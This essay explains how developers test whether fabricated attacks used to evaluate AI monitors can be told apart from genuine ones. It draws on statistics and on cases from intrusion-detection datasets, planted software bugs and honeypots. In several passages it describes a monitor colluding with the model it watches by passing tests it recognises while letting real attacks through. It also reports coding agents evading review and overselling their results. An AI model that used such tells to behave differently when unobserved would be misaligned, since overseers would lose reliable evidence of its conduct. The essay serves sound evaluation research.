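# Testing whether fabricated attacks can be told apart from real ones

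## What fabricated attacks are for and how their realism is tested

Companies that use AI systems to work on code, correspondence or customer records often have a second system, called a monitor, that reads the first one's actions or outputs and flags the harmful ones. Many monitors are AI models themselves. Some watch live and can block an action, while others review transcripts afterwards. A transcript records an AI system's conversation or work session, including its tool calls (the commands it issues to other software) and their results. To find out what a monitor misses, developers test it on fabricated attacks, which are examples of harmful behaviour that they make for the test and that attempt no real harm. The monitor's purpose is to catch genuine attacks, meaning harmful behaviour that a person or an AI system produced of its own accord in real use.

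If a monitor can recognise fabricated attacks, it may handle them differently from genuine ones, and its test results would then be a poor guide to how it handles genuine attacks. A discriminator test measures how recognisable the fabrications are. The tester mixes fabricated and genuine examples, hides which is which, and asks a discriminator to sort them. The discriminator can be a trained classifier, a language model given written instructions, or a person. The same problem arises when security teams simulate intrusions and when airports insert images of weapons into the X-rays their screeners inspect.

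### Why developers fabricate attacks

Genuine attacks are scarce. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* analysed 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents. Of the sessions from a public dataset, 1.9% contained severe monitor evasion, in which the agent weakens review of its work without the user's permission, and 1.8% contained severe overselling of results. At those rates, a developer would have to search more than 5,000 sessions to find 100 severe examples of one behaviour. Outright sabotage or data theft is presumably even rarer.

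Developers also can't reliably measure a monitor's miss rate, the share of attacks it fails to flag, using real attacks, because any collection of them leaves out the ones that slipped past every check. With fabricated attacks, the tester knows which attacks the monitor should flag.

Waiting for genuine attacks is also risky, because an attack may do damage before it becomes test data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported on incidents involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI classed two of them as "critical", yet did not discover or disclose them until months later.

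### Monitors that might cooperate with the system they watch

How realistic a fabricated attack has to be depends on whether the monitor might deliberately behave differently in tests than in real use. There is no reason to expect this from a keyword filter or a small model that nobody suspects of scheming, so an attack that looks staged can still test such a monitor fairly if it is about as hard to detect as a real one.

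Another worry is that a capable AI model used as a monitor might cooperate with the system it watches, most obviously if the two are copies of the same model. It could flag every attack it recognises as a test and let the real ones pass, so its test results would look excellent but would be no guide to its performance in real use. The same worry applies to any test of a model that may be scheming. According to *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem for eval realism*, alignment evaluations are reassuring only to the extent that the model cannot reliably distinguish them from deployment.

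Grosse's *Three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*, a post on an Anthropic blog, outlines how a company might argue that a dangerous model is safe to use. Commenters discussing it disagreed about how much realism a test needs. One said that for some safety tests "it's fine if the situations are visibly fake". Another agreed about monitors the developer trusts, but said that tests of an untrusted monitor depend on realism, because if the monitor cannot tell fabricated attacks from real ones, testers can lower the probability that an attack it sees is real.

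Suppose, for illustration, that testers insert 99 fabricated attacks for every genuine one. If a monitor cannot tell them apart, any given attack has a 1 in 100 chance of being genuine as far as it can tell. If it lets attacks pass, 99 of every 100 lapses will therefore involve fabricated attacks, where the testers know the right answer. If the monitor can recognise half of the fabricated attacks, about 1 in 50 of the remaining attacks is genuine, so letting one pass still carries a high risk of detection. If it can recognise 98 of the 99, a remaining attack is as likely to be genuine as fabricated.

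Genuine attacks are rare, so testers can easily outnumber them with fabricated ones. A colluding monitor has to let real attacks through reliably, whenever they come. The commenters thought it harder to test the agent that carries out the work in this way. An agent bent on harm can wait for one good opportunity among thousands of ordinary tasks, so testers would have to fake opportunities on that scale.

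### Staged scenarios and edited records

Developers fabricate attacks in two ways. They either invent a whole scenario, including the user, the files and the tool results, and let a model act in it, or they edit an attack into the record of a real session.

In a simulated audit, a common form of staging, one model (the auditor) sets up a situation to test another (the target). A honeypot is a staged scenario that the target should take for real, so that the developer can observe its reaction. Staging elicits the target's own behaviour, but every part of the setting has to pass for real. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) describes an auditor that by default has to write the target's instructions, tools and even codebase from scratch. These inventions often contain tells, which are features that give a fabricated example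 away. One commenter on Grosse's post gave the example of a user asking a model to proofread an unpublished graduate textbook on analytic number theory. Such requests would be hard to fabricate in large numbers, and the commenter added that detecting fakes is generally easier than generating them.

Editing real transcripts avoids much of this labour. Another commenter proposed it for testers who cannot make tasks that look real. They would take a genuine session, insert a fake attack, and hope that the monitor cannot distinguish it from a real one. Because the rest of the session is authentic, only the insertion or the places where it joins the original text can give the fake away. An edited transcript doesn't show what the agent would have done, so it can test a monitor that reads the transcript but not the agent that produced it.

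Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) applied this method on a large scale. The researchers had a language model insert failures, such as exposed passwords and unauthorised deletions, into real coding sessions, and used the resulting 2,904 transcripts to compare 16 models as monitors. They chose the method because it keeps the context realistic while giving every transcript a known failure. A filter then removed implausible results, such as transcripts in which the editing model had written a tool's output without any command that would have produced it. The method is weakest for the most serious attacks, because catastrophes proved hard to insert plausibly. Only 45 of the 2,904 transcripts reached the top of the ten-point severity scale.

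### The steps of a discriminator test

The tester compares a collection of fabricated examples with a reference sample of genuine ones. Genuine attacks would be the natural reference for fabricated attacks, but they are scarce, so testers often use ordinary sessions in which nothing went wrong. A discriminator can then score well just by picking the more harmful example. Kissane and colleagues found evidence of this shortcut when they compared audits with everyday coding sessions from one of the researchers, and they built a second reference sample that included real conversations with harmful requests.

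Next the tester hides the labels and anything that could reveal them, such as file names or differences in formatting. Grosse suggests having a small model censor clues such as dates in every input, test and real alike, so that the censoring is not itself a clue. But the discriminator should see the same version of each input as the monitor. If the tester removes a date only from the discriminator's copy, the test can't detect whether that date would reveal to the monitor that the attack is fabricated.

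The tester then trains the discriminator on part of the material, or writes a prompt for it, and scores it on held-out examples, since a classifier could do well on examples it has already seen by memorising them. A prompted model needs no training, but a tester who keeps rewording the prompt until the model does well on one set of transcripts has fitted the prompt to that set, and needs fresh transcripts for the final score. Finally, the tester compares that score with chance, the score expected from guessing.

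Statisticians call the version with a trained classifier the classifier two-sample test. A two-sample test asks whether two sets of examples could come from the same distribution. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, lay out the procedure:

1. Give the examples from one set the label 0 and an equal number from the other set the label 1.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training part and a test part.
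3. Train a classifier on the first part to estimate, for any example, the probability that its label is 1.
4. Count the share of test examples for which this estimate falls on the correct side of one half.
5. Compute the p-value, the probability of a share at least that high if the two distributions were the same.

If the distributions are the same, an example contains no information about its label, and the classifier can do no better than chance. The number of correct answers among n test examples then follows a binomial distribution with success probability 1/2. For large n, the accuracy is approximately normal, with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n).

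If accuracy is clearly above one half, the tester can infer that the two samples come from different populations. Accuracy near one half means that this classifier, with this much training data, found no difference. The highest accuracy any classifier can achieve depends on the total variation distance between the two distributions (the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event), and a particular classifier may be much less accurate than that.

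*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out that holding out data prevents the test statistic from using the full sample, which makes the method unsuitable for small datasets, and that counting right and wrong answers makes it less sensitive. The original proposal, which Lopez-Paz and Oquab credit to Friedman, trained the classifier on all the data, used it to score every example, and applied an ordinary one-dimensional test to the two sets of scores.

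### Classifiers, prompted models and people

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples whatever separates the two collections, including features that no reader would notice. To find these differences, Lopez-Paz and Oquab recommend looking at the examples the classifier labels most confidently and the features that most influence its decisions. Khanal and Narayan (2026), in *State Machine Guided Multi-Relational Synthetic Data from Logs for Anomaly Detection*, used such a classifier on synthetic system logs, the records that software keeps of its own operation. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, it scored 0.503 against logs from their method and between 0.524 and 0.721 against logs from the rival methods. When they removed the component that determines which events can follow others, the score rose to 0.621, evidently because the classifier had picked up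 the broken sequences.

A prompted language model needs no labelled examples, which helps when few real ones are available. It relies on what it already associates with tests, and this can mislead it. When Kissane and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, rate single transcripts for realism, it sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests. This method measures something close to evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use.

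People are the slowest discriminators, but they can give reasons for their judgments. The Turing test uses human judges to tell machines from people. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI system at once, then judged which was the person. They mostly made small talk, but those who said something strange or tried a standard trick for overriding a model's instructions were right most often. A person reading a finished transcript cannot probe in this way.

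### Scoring the discriminator

In a small example, a discriminator scores four fabricated and four genuine transcripts from 0 to 1 for how fake they look. The fabricated ones get 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the genuine ones get 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. With a cut-off at 0.5, the discriminator labels three of the four transcripts in each group correctly. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for the two groups, here 75%, and chance is 50%. Balanced accuracy is less misleading than plain accuracy when the groups differ in size. With 90 genuine and 10 fabricated transcripts, a discriminator that labels everything genuine has a plain accuracy of 90% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

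AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the discriminator scores a random fabricated example as more fake than a random genuine one. It doesn't depend on a cut-off, and chance is 0.5. The eight transcripts form 16 pairs of one fabricated and one genuine. The fabricated transcript has the higher score in 13 of them, so the AUROC is 13/16, or 0.81. If the cut-off moves to 0.95, the discriminator labels every transcript genuine and balanced accuracy falls to 50%, but the AUROC stays at 0.81. Low balanced accuracy can therefore result from a badly placed cut-off even when the discriminator ranks the examples well.

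A judge sees one simulated and one real transcript together and is asked which is real. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the simulated one. If the judge in the example always picks the transcript with the lower score, it picks the simulated one in 3 of the 16 pairs, a win rate of 19%. When there are no ties, this judge's win rate is exactly 1 minus the AUROC.

*Measuring eval awareness* reports that judge models rated a test transcript as more realistic when it came second in the pair. The gap between the two positions was 30 to 43 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 7 to 9 for the larger Opus 4.5. A tester therefore has to show each pair in both orders, or at least balance the orders across pairs.

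A higher win rate is better only up to 50%, because the distance from 50% in either direction shows whether the judge can separate fabricated attacks from genuine ones. In an experiment by Jones and Bergen, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a young, introverted person fluent in internet slang, and judges took it for the human in 73% of games. If the judges had been guessing, the win rate over 254 games would have had a standard deviation of about 3 points, so 73% is about seven standard deviations above chance if the games are treated as independent. The judges were responding to some difference between the model and the people but misinterpreted it, so reversing every verdict would have identified the machine 73% of the time. Similarly, fabricated attacks with a win rate of 90% would be as easy to distinguish from genuine ones as those with a win rate of 10%.

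### Sampling error and controls

Random guessing averages 50% accuracy in the long run, but scores on a small test set can be well above or below that. With 100 test examples, half of them fabricated, the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, so about 95% of pure guessers would score between 40% and 60%. With 400 examples, the range is still 45% to 55%. Brain-imaging researchers are familiar with this problem because they often work with few recordings. *Machine learning classification of active viewing of pain and non-pain images* reports that accuracy on 200 two-way trials has to exceed 56% to be significant at the 0.05 level and 61% at the 0.001 level. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* reports that classifiers have reached accuracies as high as 70% on small datasets whose labels carried no information.

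Small samples can also hide a real difference. Lopez-Paz and Oquab derive a formula for the power of the test, the probability that it detects a difference that exists. For a classifier with a true accuracy of 1/2 + ε on n test examples, the power is approximately

Φ( (ε√n − z/2) / √(1/4 − ε²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is 1.645 for a significance level of 5%. A classifier that is right 55% of the time in the long run has a power of only 26% with 100 test examples, so the test would miss the difference about three times in four. With 1,000 examples the power is 94%. When a tester reports that a discriminator "did no better than chance", the number of examples decides how much that means. Kissane and colleagues compared each audit with 25 real coding sessions, and a guessing judge's win rate for a single audit would have a standard deviation of 10 points. Averaging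 over many audits reduces this error, though not as fast as new real sessions would, since every audit meets the same 25.

To check the procedure itself, the tester splits the genuine examples at random into two halves, labels one half "fabricated", and runs the whole test on them. If the score is not near chance, a label has leaked or the calculation of chance is wrong. Lopez-Paz and Oquab ran comparisons of this kind on machine-learning papers sorted by topic. Their neural-network classifier wrongly detected a difference in 0.2% of runs when both samples came from the same topic, and correctly detected one in every run when the topics differed.

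Kissane and colleagues used pairs of real transcripts to test the judge for bias. The Claude judge consistently rated real conversations with harmful requests as less realistic than ordinary coding sessions. A fabricated attack could therefore score below 50% just because it is an attack, so it is fairer to compare its score with that of real harmful transcripts.

The opposite control uses an example that any competent discriminator should catch. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Their judges took it for the human in only 23% of games, so they could evidently detect a difference when it was large enough. If ELIZA had also scored near 50%, the results for the newer models would have been worthless, because inattentive judges would have produced the same figure.

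### From the discriminator to the monitor

Developers run discriminator tests to learn about the model under test. For audits, Kissane and colleagues argue cautiously that if models have a hard time distinguishing audits from real deployments, they are less likely to be able to fake good behaviour in audits and misbehave in deployment. The corresponding argument for monitors is that if a discriminator could not separate fabricated attacks from genuine ones, the monitor could not do so either, so its performance on the fabricated attacks is a fair guide to its performance on genuine ones. This argument depends on assumptions about what the discriminator and the monitor can each see and how capable each of them is.

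## Simulated intrusions and planted bugs in security data

Intrusion detection systems read network traffic, or the records that individual machines keep, and raise an alarm at signs of an attack. Security researchers have long tested them on fabricated attacks. In one well-documented case, outsiders later worked out which traces the fabrication had left in the data and how much these had inflated the results. The data came from two evaluations that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran in 1998 and 1999 for DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense.

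### The simulated air base

The laboratory wanted test data that it could share with other researchers. *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, describes three ways they considered making it. Attacking a working network and recording the result would have exposed private messages and endangered the systems. Inserting attacks into recorded traffic would have meant removing everything confidential from every email and file transfer, and they found it hard to insert attacks without introducing artefacts. They therefore built a private network that imitated a small Air Force base connected to the Internet, and ran ordinary traffic and attacks on it.

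Programs simulated secretaries, programmers and managers, each with typical commands, login times and session lengths. A few real machines were made to look like thousands. Some emails came from public mailing lists, and others were random text that matched the frequencies of words and word pairs in about 10,000 real messages. Each attack took between a week and a month to prepare. The team made stealthier versions of some attacks, and when an attack used an unusual service, they had simulated users produce innocent traffic of the same kind.

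The 1998 data contained more than 300 attacks of 38 types. At ten false alarms a day, the best systems detected 63% to 93% of the attacks whose types had appeared in the training data, depending on the category, but missed roughly half of the attacks of new types in two categories. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, describes the 1999 round, which involved eight research sites and more than 200 attacks of 58 types.

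### McHugh's critique

In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, a detailed critique published in 2000, McHugh objected above all to how the laboratory measured false alarms. Ordinary traffic causes these alarms, so a false alarm rate measured on simulated traffic is informative only if that traffic sets off alarms about as often as real traffic does. The laboratory had matched some statistics of real traffic, such as the words in emails, but had published no evidence that detectors behaved the same way on simulated and real traffic.

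Real Internet traffic is full of what network researchers call "crud", such as malformed packets and sudden floods from badly written software, and some of it looks just like an attack. As far as McHugh could tell, the simulation had none. It also had suspiciously little traffic. McHugh put the average on most days at a few tens of kilobits per second for a base with "hundreds" of workstations, while a single university building with about 100 workstations averaged about 500 kilobits per second. More traffic should mean more false alarms, so the reported false alarm rates were probably too low.

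The attacks were unrealistic as a group, even where individual attacks were working exploits. Only 64 of the 311 attacks were probes, which are by far the most common kind in practice. Many of the attacks also hit the same few machines, so a participant could have improved its score by watching only those machines, although McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing so.

McHugh's answer to whether all this mattered was "Perhaps and perhaps not." Many good experiments use contrived settings, but the experimenter must show that the setting did not affect the outcome, for instance with a pilot study. McHugh had no measurements of the effect either.

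### A detector that reads one byte

In *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, Mahoney and Chan (2003) describe a detector so simple that it "could not possibly work". It reads one byte in the packet that opens each incoming connection. During training it records which of the 256 possible values occur, and afterwards it raises an alarm at any new value.

The best version of the detector used the third byte of the sender's address. On the 1999 data, it detected 79 of 177 attacks, or 45%, with 43 false alarms. The top four systems in the official evaluation detected 40% to 55%, with up to 100 false alarms allowed. When Mahoney and Chan mixed the simulated traffic with an equal duration of real traffic from a university server, the same detector found no attacks.

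Another version read the time-to-live field, a counter that stops lost packets from circulating forever. Its detections fell from 24 to 5, and its false alarms rose from 4 to 43. In the simulation, many attack packets had a time-to-live value one lower than that of ordinary packets. Mahoney and Chan believe this difference arose because the laboratory generated attacks and ordinary traffic on different physical machines, not because of how the attacks worked.

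A small irregularity like this was conspicuous because the simulated background was so uniform:

| Feature of incoming traffic | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Different sender addresses | 29 | 24,924 |
| Different time-to-live values | 9 | 177 |
| Different TCP window sizes (how much data a machine will accept at once) | 7 | 523 |
| Different browsers and other web clients | 5 | 807 |
| Mail connections without the usual greeting | none | 3% |

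The real sample had more connections, which explains some but not most of the difference. For example, it had fewer mail connections than the simulation, but senders gave 1,839 different names in one common form of the greeting, compared with 3 in the simulation.

The last row of the table shows how an artifact in the simulated background traffic can give away the attacks. Two of the simulated attacks, a flood of mail and a break-in through the mail server, were the only mail connections that skipped the greeting. A detector could catch both by flagging any mail connection without a greeting, but that rule would produce many false alarms on real traffic. An attacker could also evade it by adding a greeting, without affecting the attack.

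More elaborate detectors were vulnerable to the same problem. Several of Mahoney and Chan's own systems give a never-before-seen value the score

tn/r,

where t is the time since the last surprise, n is the number of training examples and r is the number of different values among them. The idea is that a new value is more alarming in a field that has rarely varied. For sender addresses, n/r is about 50,650/29, or 1,750, in the simulated traffic and 210,297/24,924, or 8, in the real traffic. An unfamiliar address therefore counts about 200 times as much in the simulation, even before t is taken into account. On a public web server, unfamiliar addresses are normal.

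### Detection rates after mixing in real traffic

Mahoney and Chan proposed keeping the simulated attacks, which they considered mostly sound, and mixing real traffic into the simulated background. The simulated background could stay because the mixture is practically as varied as real traffic alone. If the simulated background contains 29 addresses and the real traffic 24,924, the mixture has between 24,924 and 24,953. But they had to make sure that a detector could not model the two parts separately. For example, all the real traffic went to one server, so for one detector they rewrote the real traffic's destination addresses to match the simulated machines.

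They tested four of their own detectors with a limit of 100 false alarms. On the mixed traffic, detections fell from 128 to 41 for NETAD, from 87 to 30 for LERAD, from 51 to 23 for PHAD and from 47 to 12 for ALAD. They also judged whether each detection had a plausible cause. For example, an odd request to a web server is a plausible sign of an attack on that server, but an unfamiliar sender is not. The share of detections with a plausible cause rose from 34–61% to 67–83%. LERAD had made 26 detections mainly because of the sender's address, but it made none for that reason on the mixed traffic.

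The tells explain only part of the drop. LERAD lost 33 of its 38 implausible detections, but it also lost 24 of its 49 plausible ones. Real traffic sets off more false alarms, so a detector limited to a fixed number of them has to raise its threshold and misses attacks that it had detected for good reasons. The quiet background that McHugh complained of had therefore also inflated the results.

These figures are not estimates of performance in the field, because the real traffic came from one university server and contained some attacks of its own, and Mahoney and Chan call their criteria for a plausible detection "somewhat subjective". The detectors learned what was normal in the data and flagged the exceptions. Nobody had designed them to exploit flaws in the simulation, but the fabricated attacks stood out for reasons unrelated to being attacks.

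### Realism checks on simulated logs in 2026

Some developers of simulated data now look for such shortcuts themselves. For *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) built a simulator modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. It produces about 415,000 events a day from 35 log sources and simulates 26 types of attack.

One set of checks compares the simulated logs with public records of real systems. The distribution of how computing tasks end is within a total variation distance of 0.036 of the distribution in a trace that Google released from one of its clusters. But the simulated people are too alike, as the simulated traffic was in 1999. Their Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, is 0.05, compared with 0.25 to 0.70 in the reference data. Canale repeated the comparison of detection methods with a more varied population, and the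 methods ranked in the same order.

A separate "shortcut audit" looks for the kind of flaw that Mahoney and Chan exploited. It measures how well each kind of information, on its own, separates attack events from ordinary events in the simulation. Identifiers such as names and device numbers give an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance. The structure of the log entries gives 0.61, timing 0.63 and content 0.72. Content should separate the two, since an attack consists of doing something unusual. The timing figure is harder to interpret, because some of the simulated attackers work at night, as real ones might. This kind of audit can show that the simulated attacks lack a particular shortcut, but it can't show that they resemble real attacks, because it includes none.

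Canale also ran the detection methods on a real login log from Los Alamos National Laboratory that marks the activity of a red team (people hired to play the attackers). At ten false alarms a day, the methods found red-team activity only once. In the simulation, a complete system kept 61% of the attacks at about six false alarms a day. The real log covers a single source and lacks the tables that link people to their devices, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of simulation. Canale therefore treats the simulated successes as best cases.

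Khanal and Narayan also tested whether their synthetic system logs, which a classifier could hardly distinguish from real ones, were useful for training detectors. They added the logs to real training data and measured how well the resulting detectors found anomalies in real logs they had held back. When they removed the component that works out which states a program passes through, the share of valid transitions in the synthetic logs fell from 0.985 to 0.714, and the score for detecting rare events (the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.511 to 0.341. Removing the component also made the logs easier to recognise as synthetic.

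Earlier researchers fabricated attacks on mobile phone networks more crudely, by multiplying the normal number of text messages in an area by 169.5, or its Internet traffic by 43.3. Hussain, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Diff-DDoS*, trained detectors on such attacks and tested them on subtler ones. They made the subtler attacks by training a generative model on normal traffic and multiplying the messages or Internet traffic in its output by only 2 to 5. The detectors' F1 score, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct, fell by between 47% and 100%. This shows that detectors that work on one kind of fabricated attack may do much worse on another. The drop is little evidence of how they would perform on genuine attacks, because the subtler attacks are also fabricated, and much smaller.

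### Planted bugs and natural ones

Software testers are also short of genuine examples. Few real bugs come with a known cause and an input that triggers them, so researchers plant bugs in working programs and count how many a tool finds. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) examined whether this is a fair test of fuzzers, which run a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and record which ones crash it. They ran eight fuzzers on 20 test programs, using more than 80 years of processor time.

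Fuzzers found 828 of the 978 planted bugs in 16 test programs from a bug-finding competition. They found none of the 50 natural bugs that other people had already reported in the same programs.

Most of the planted bugs came from a tool called LAVA. It finds bytes of the input that the program reads but hardly uses, and inserts code that corrupts memory when those bytes have a particular value. A fuzzer that changes inputs at random has about a one in four billion chance of hitting a given 32-bit value. But the compiled program contains the value, so a tester can extract all such constants and give the fuzzer a list to try. The popular fuzzer AFL found 655 of 861 planted bugs in day-long runs with this list, compared with 15 without it.

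A later version of LAVA made the trigger depend on three parts of the input, for example by requiring that xy − z equal a certain constant. Some fuzzers defeated this by setting two of the three to 0 or 1, so that the trigger again depended on a single value. The planted bugs were also easier for fuzzers to find because they lay close to the main path through the program, which fuzzers explore first. They lay there because LAVA can be sure a bug will work only if a recorded run of the program has reached the code where it is planted.

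A score of zero out of 50 shows that the natural bugs were harder, but not whether planted bugs can rank fuzzers correctly, since the fuzzer that found the most planted bugs might also be the best at finding natural ones. The set-up may also have widened the gap. The researchers compiled the programs without the extra checks that turn subtle memory errors into crashes, because planted bugs crash without them. A fuzzer could therefore have triggered a natural bug without any visible effect.

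Other tools find bugs by reading the code, and researchers often train them on planted bugs as well. In *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022) trained a language model on code in which they had swapped one variable for another at random. The model was almost perfect on a test set made the same way. They then replaced the planted bugs in the test set with real ones from GitHub. Precision (the share of warnings that are correct) fell by 7%, and recall (the share of bugs found) fell by 56%. When they also added large amounts of correct code, to match the rarity of bugs in practice, precision fell to 3%.

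Only the drop in recall shows that the planted bugs were unlike real ones, because precision depends on how common bugs are, even when the planted bugs are realistic. Suppose a detector finds 90% of bugs and wrongly flags 2% of correct functions. If half of all functions have bugs, 98% of its warnings are correct, but if only one in 2,000 has a bug, about 2% are correct.

A further experiment by He and colleagues separates the two effects. They trained one detector in two stages, first on equal numbers of planted bugs and correct functions, and then on data in which bugs were as rare as in practice. They trained a second detector the same way, except that the second stage used real bugs instead of planted ones. On real code, precision was 36% for the first detector and 65% for the second, and recall was 6% and 14%. The second detector's training included only 626 real bugs, compared with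 about 147,000 planted ones in the first stage.

### The transfer test

These experiments on bugs are transfer tests, which check whether performance on fabricated examples predicts performance on genuine ones. The tester runs the same monitor on both and compares the results. With several monitors, the tester can also check whether they rank in the same order on both. In another version, the tester trains a detector only on fabricated examples and tests it on genuine ones.

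A transfer test directly measures what a developer wants to know, but it needs genuine examples, which are scarce. If a monitor catches 80% of genuine attacks in the long run, its measured catch rate on a sample of 20 has a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. The natural bugs in both studies also came from public reports or programmers' fixes, so they exclude bugs that nobody noticed.

Researchers have begun to run such tests on detectors that read the internal state of AI models. In *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) compress a language model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) into a much shorter summary at each point in the text. They train each summary to predict the next, which favours slow-changing information, such as the stage the reasoning has reached, over the choice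 of words. Small classifiers called probes then use the summaries to predict the model's behaviour. Probes trained only on synthetic reasoning also worked on reasoning the model generated itself.

This could have succeeded even if the synthetic reasoning could be told apart from the model's own, since the summary may have removed differences in wording that a discriminator could have used. The result is encouraging for developers who have to train probes on fabricated text, although reasoning that a model produces in an experiment is not a genuine attack.

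### Why the two tests can disagree

A discriminator test checks for any difference between fabricated and genuine examples, while a transfer test detects only differences that change the monitor's performance. Fabricated examples that differ only in ways that don't affect the monitor can therefore fail the first test and pass the second.

The 1999 data contained such a tell in the type-of-service field, which a packet's sender can use to ask for special handling. Mahoney and Chan found 4 values in the simulated traffic and 44 in the real traffic, so a classifier could have used the field to recognise much of the real traffic. But no attack had an unusual value, so the field did not help detectors find attacks. The time-to-live field also differed between simulated and real traffic, and that difference did help detectors, which made their results misleading.

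Whether a tell is harmless depends on the monitor. Bundt and colleagues mention that planted bugs may have obviously machine-generated variable names. This makes no difference to a fuzzer that only runs the program, but a language model reviewing the source code could find the bugs by those names alone. A discriminator that reads the code would give the same warning in both cases, which would be a false alarm for the fuzzer.

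The tests can also disagree in the other direction. A developer could plant bugs that no discriminator can tell from real ones, yet measure a precision of 98% that drops to 2% in use because the test set contained too many bugs. Comparing individual examples does not show that the proportion of bugs is wrong.

If a monitor might cooperate with the system it watches, any tell it can notice could become harmful. The monitor could ignore the type-of-service field in every ordinary test, and so pass a transfer test, but start using the field to recognise fabricated attacks once it had a reason to.

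## People asked to tell decoys and planted threats from real ones

A person who suspects a fake deliberately looks for signs of one, as a monitor might if it had a reason to. Computer security puts many people in this position, because defenders plant false files, passwords and even whole websites, hoping intruders will take them for real. Airports also plant false weapons in X-ray images to test their staff.

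### Synthetic profiles in copied websites

*Defense of the Clones* (Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis, 2025) presents PARALLAX, a system that copies a live website and uses the copy as a honeypot. A visitor who enters a wrong password on the real site lands on the copy, where any password opens the administrator's pages. After ten minutes the system blocks the visitor and resets the copy.

The copy must not expose real customers' data, so PARALLAX searches the site's database for sensitive columns. It can identify these by their names, by how random their contents look, by whether only a logged-in user can reach them, or by using a language model. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 then receives the sensitive entries and writes fake replacements.

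To find out whether people could recognise such data, the researchers recruited 100 online workers at $12 an hour. Each worker saw ten pairs of profiles. A profile gave a person's name, gender, location, relationship status, employer, email address and password. For each pair, the workers said whether both profiles were real, both were synthetic, or only one was real, and if so, which one. They also explained each choice. Every pair contained one real and one synthetic profile, but the workers did not know this.

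Participants gave the right answer 29% of the time. Random choice among four answers would give 25%, and Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis conclude that people cannot effectively tell the two kinds of data apart. But for 1,000 independent answers, random choice has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so 29% is almost three standard deviations above that 25%. However, 25% is the correct chance rate only if people who are guessing choose all four answers equally often.

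Looking only at the workers who called one profile real and the other synthetic is safer. Answers that swapped the two made up 39% of the wrong answers, or about 28% of all answers. The workers who saw a difference were therefore right 51% of the time, about what guessing would produce. So the conclusion holds for these workers and these profiles.

The workers' explanations fit this result. They looked for common names, standard email formats, employers that suited the location, and passwords of believable complexity. Those who were right gave much the same reasons as those who were wrong. Some rejected real profiles because of unusual details.

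The reference sample was itself partly artificial. The researchers took personal details from one leaked dataset and passwords from another, so the password in a "real" profile was unrelated to the person. *A Security Analysis of Honeywords* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) found that between 13% and 51% of users, depending on the website, had built their password from their own name, birthday or similar details. An intruder could look for such links in a real customer database, but the workers could not use them to judge these profiles.

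The researchers also ran five protected websites on the open Internet for two months. Visitors whom PARALLAX sent to a copy made an average of 186 requests each, compared with 28 for the others, and the researchers take this as a sign that the copies deceived attackers. But visitors who try passwords probably make more requests than casual ones anyway, and many may have been automated programs. Two standard password-guessing tools did wrongly report that they had found valid passwords on the copies. A suspicious person could expose a copy by logging in twice with different random passwords. The profile study could not have revealed this weakness, because the workers never saw the website.

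### Believable decoys and flat honeywords

*Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents* (Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues, 2009) defines believability formally. Its decoys are files such as fake receipts and tax documents, some of which contain logins that the defender monitors. In the paper's thought experiment, an adversary receives one decoy and one randomly chosen authentic document, and tries to pick the authentic one from their contents alone. A decoy is perfect if no method lets the adversary succeed with probability greater than 1/2, which corresponds to a realism win rate of 50%.

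A stricter requirement applies to sets of decoys, because an intruder who has identified some of them may learn what they have in common, such as a sentence that appears in all of them. A set is perfectly variable if an intruder who has studied all the earlier decoys still does no better than chance at identifying the next one. Fabricated attacks that come from a single template would fail this test even if each one looked authentic by itself.

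*Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) deals with stolen passwords. Websites store passwords in scrambled form, but a thief who steals the file can often recover the originals. Juels and Rivest propose storing several false passwords, called honeywords, beside each real one. They recommend 19, for a list of 20. A separate, well-protected server stores the real password's position on the list and raises an alarm if anyone tries to log in with a false one.

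A thief who has recovered a list of k passwords can either guess which one is real or pass. A method of making honeywords is "ε-flat" if ε is the highest chance any thief who guesses could have of being right. The lowest possible value is 1/k. With 20 passwords that is 5%, so a thief who guesses would have a 95% chance of setting off the alarm.

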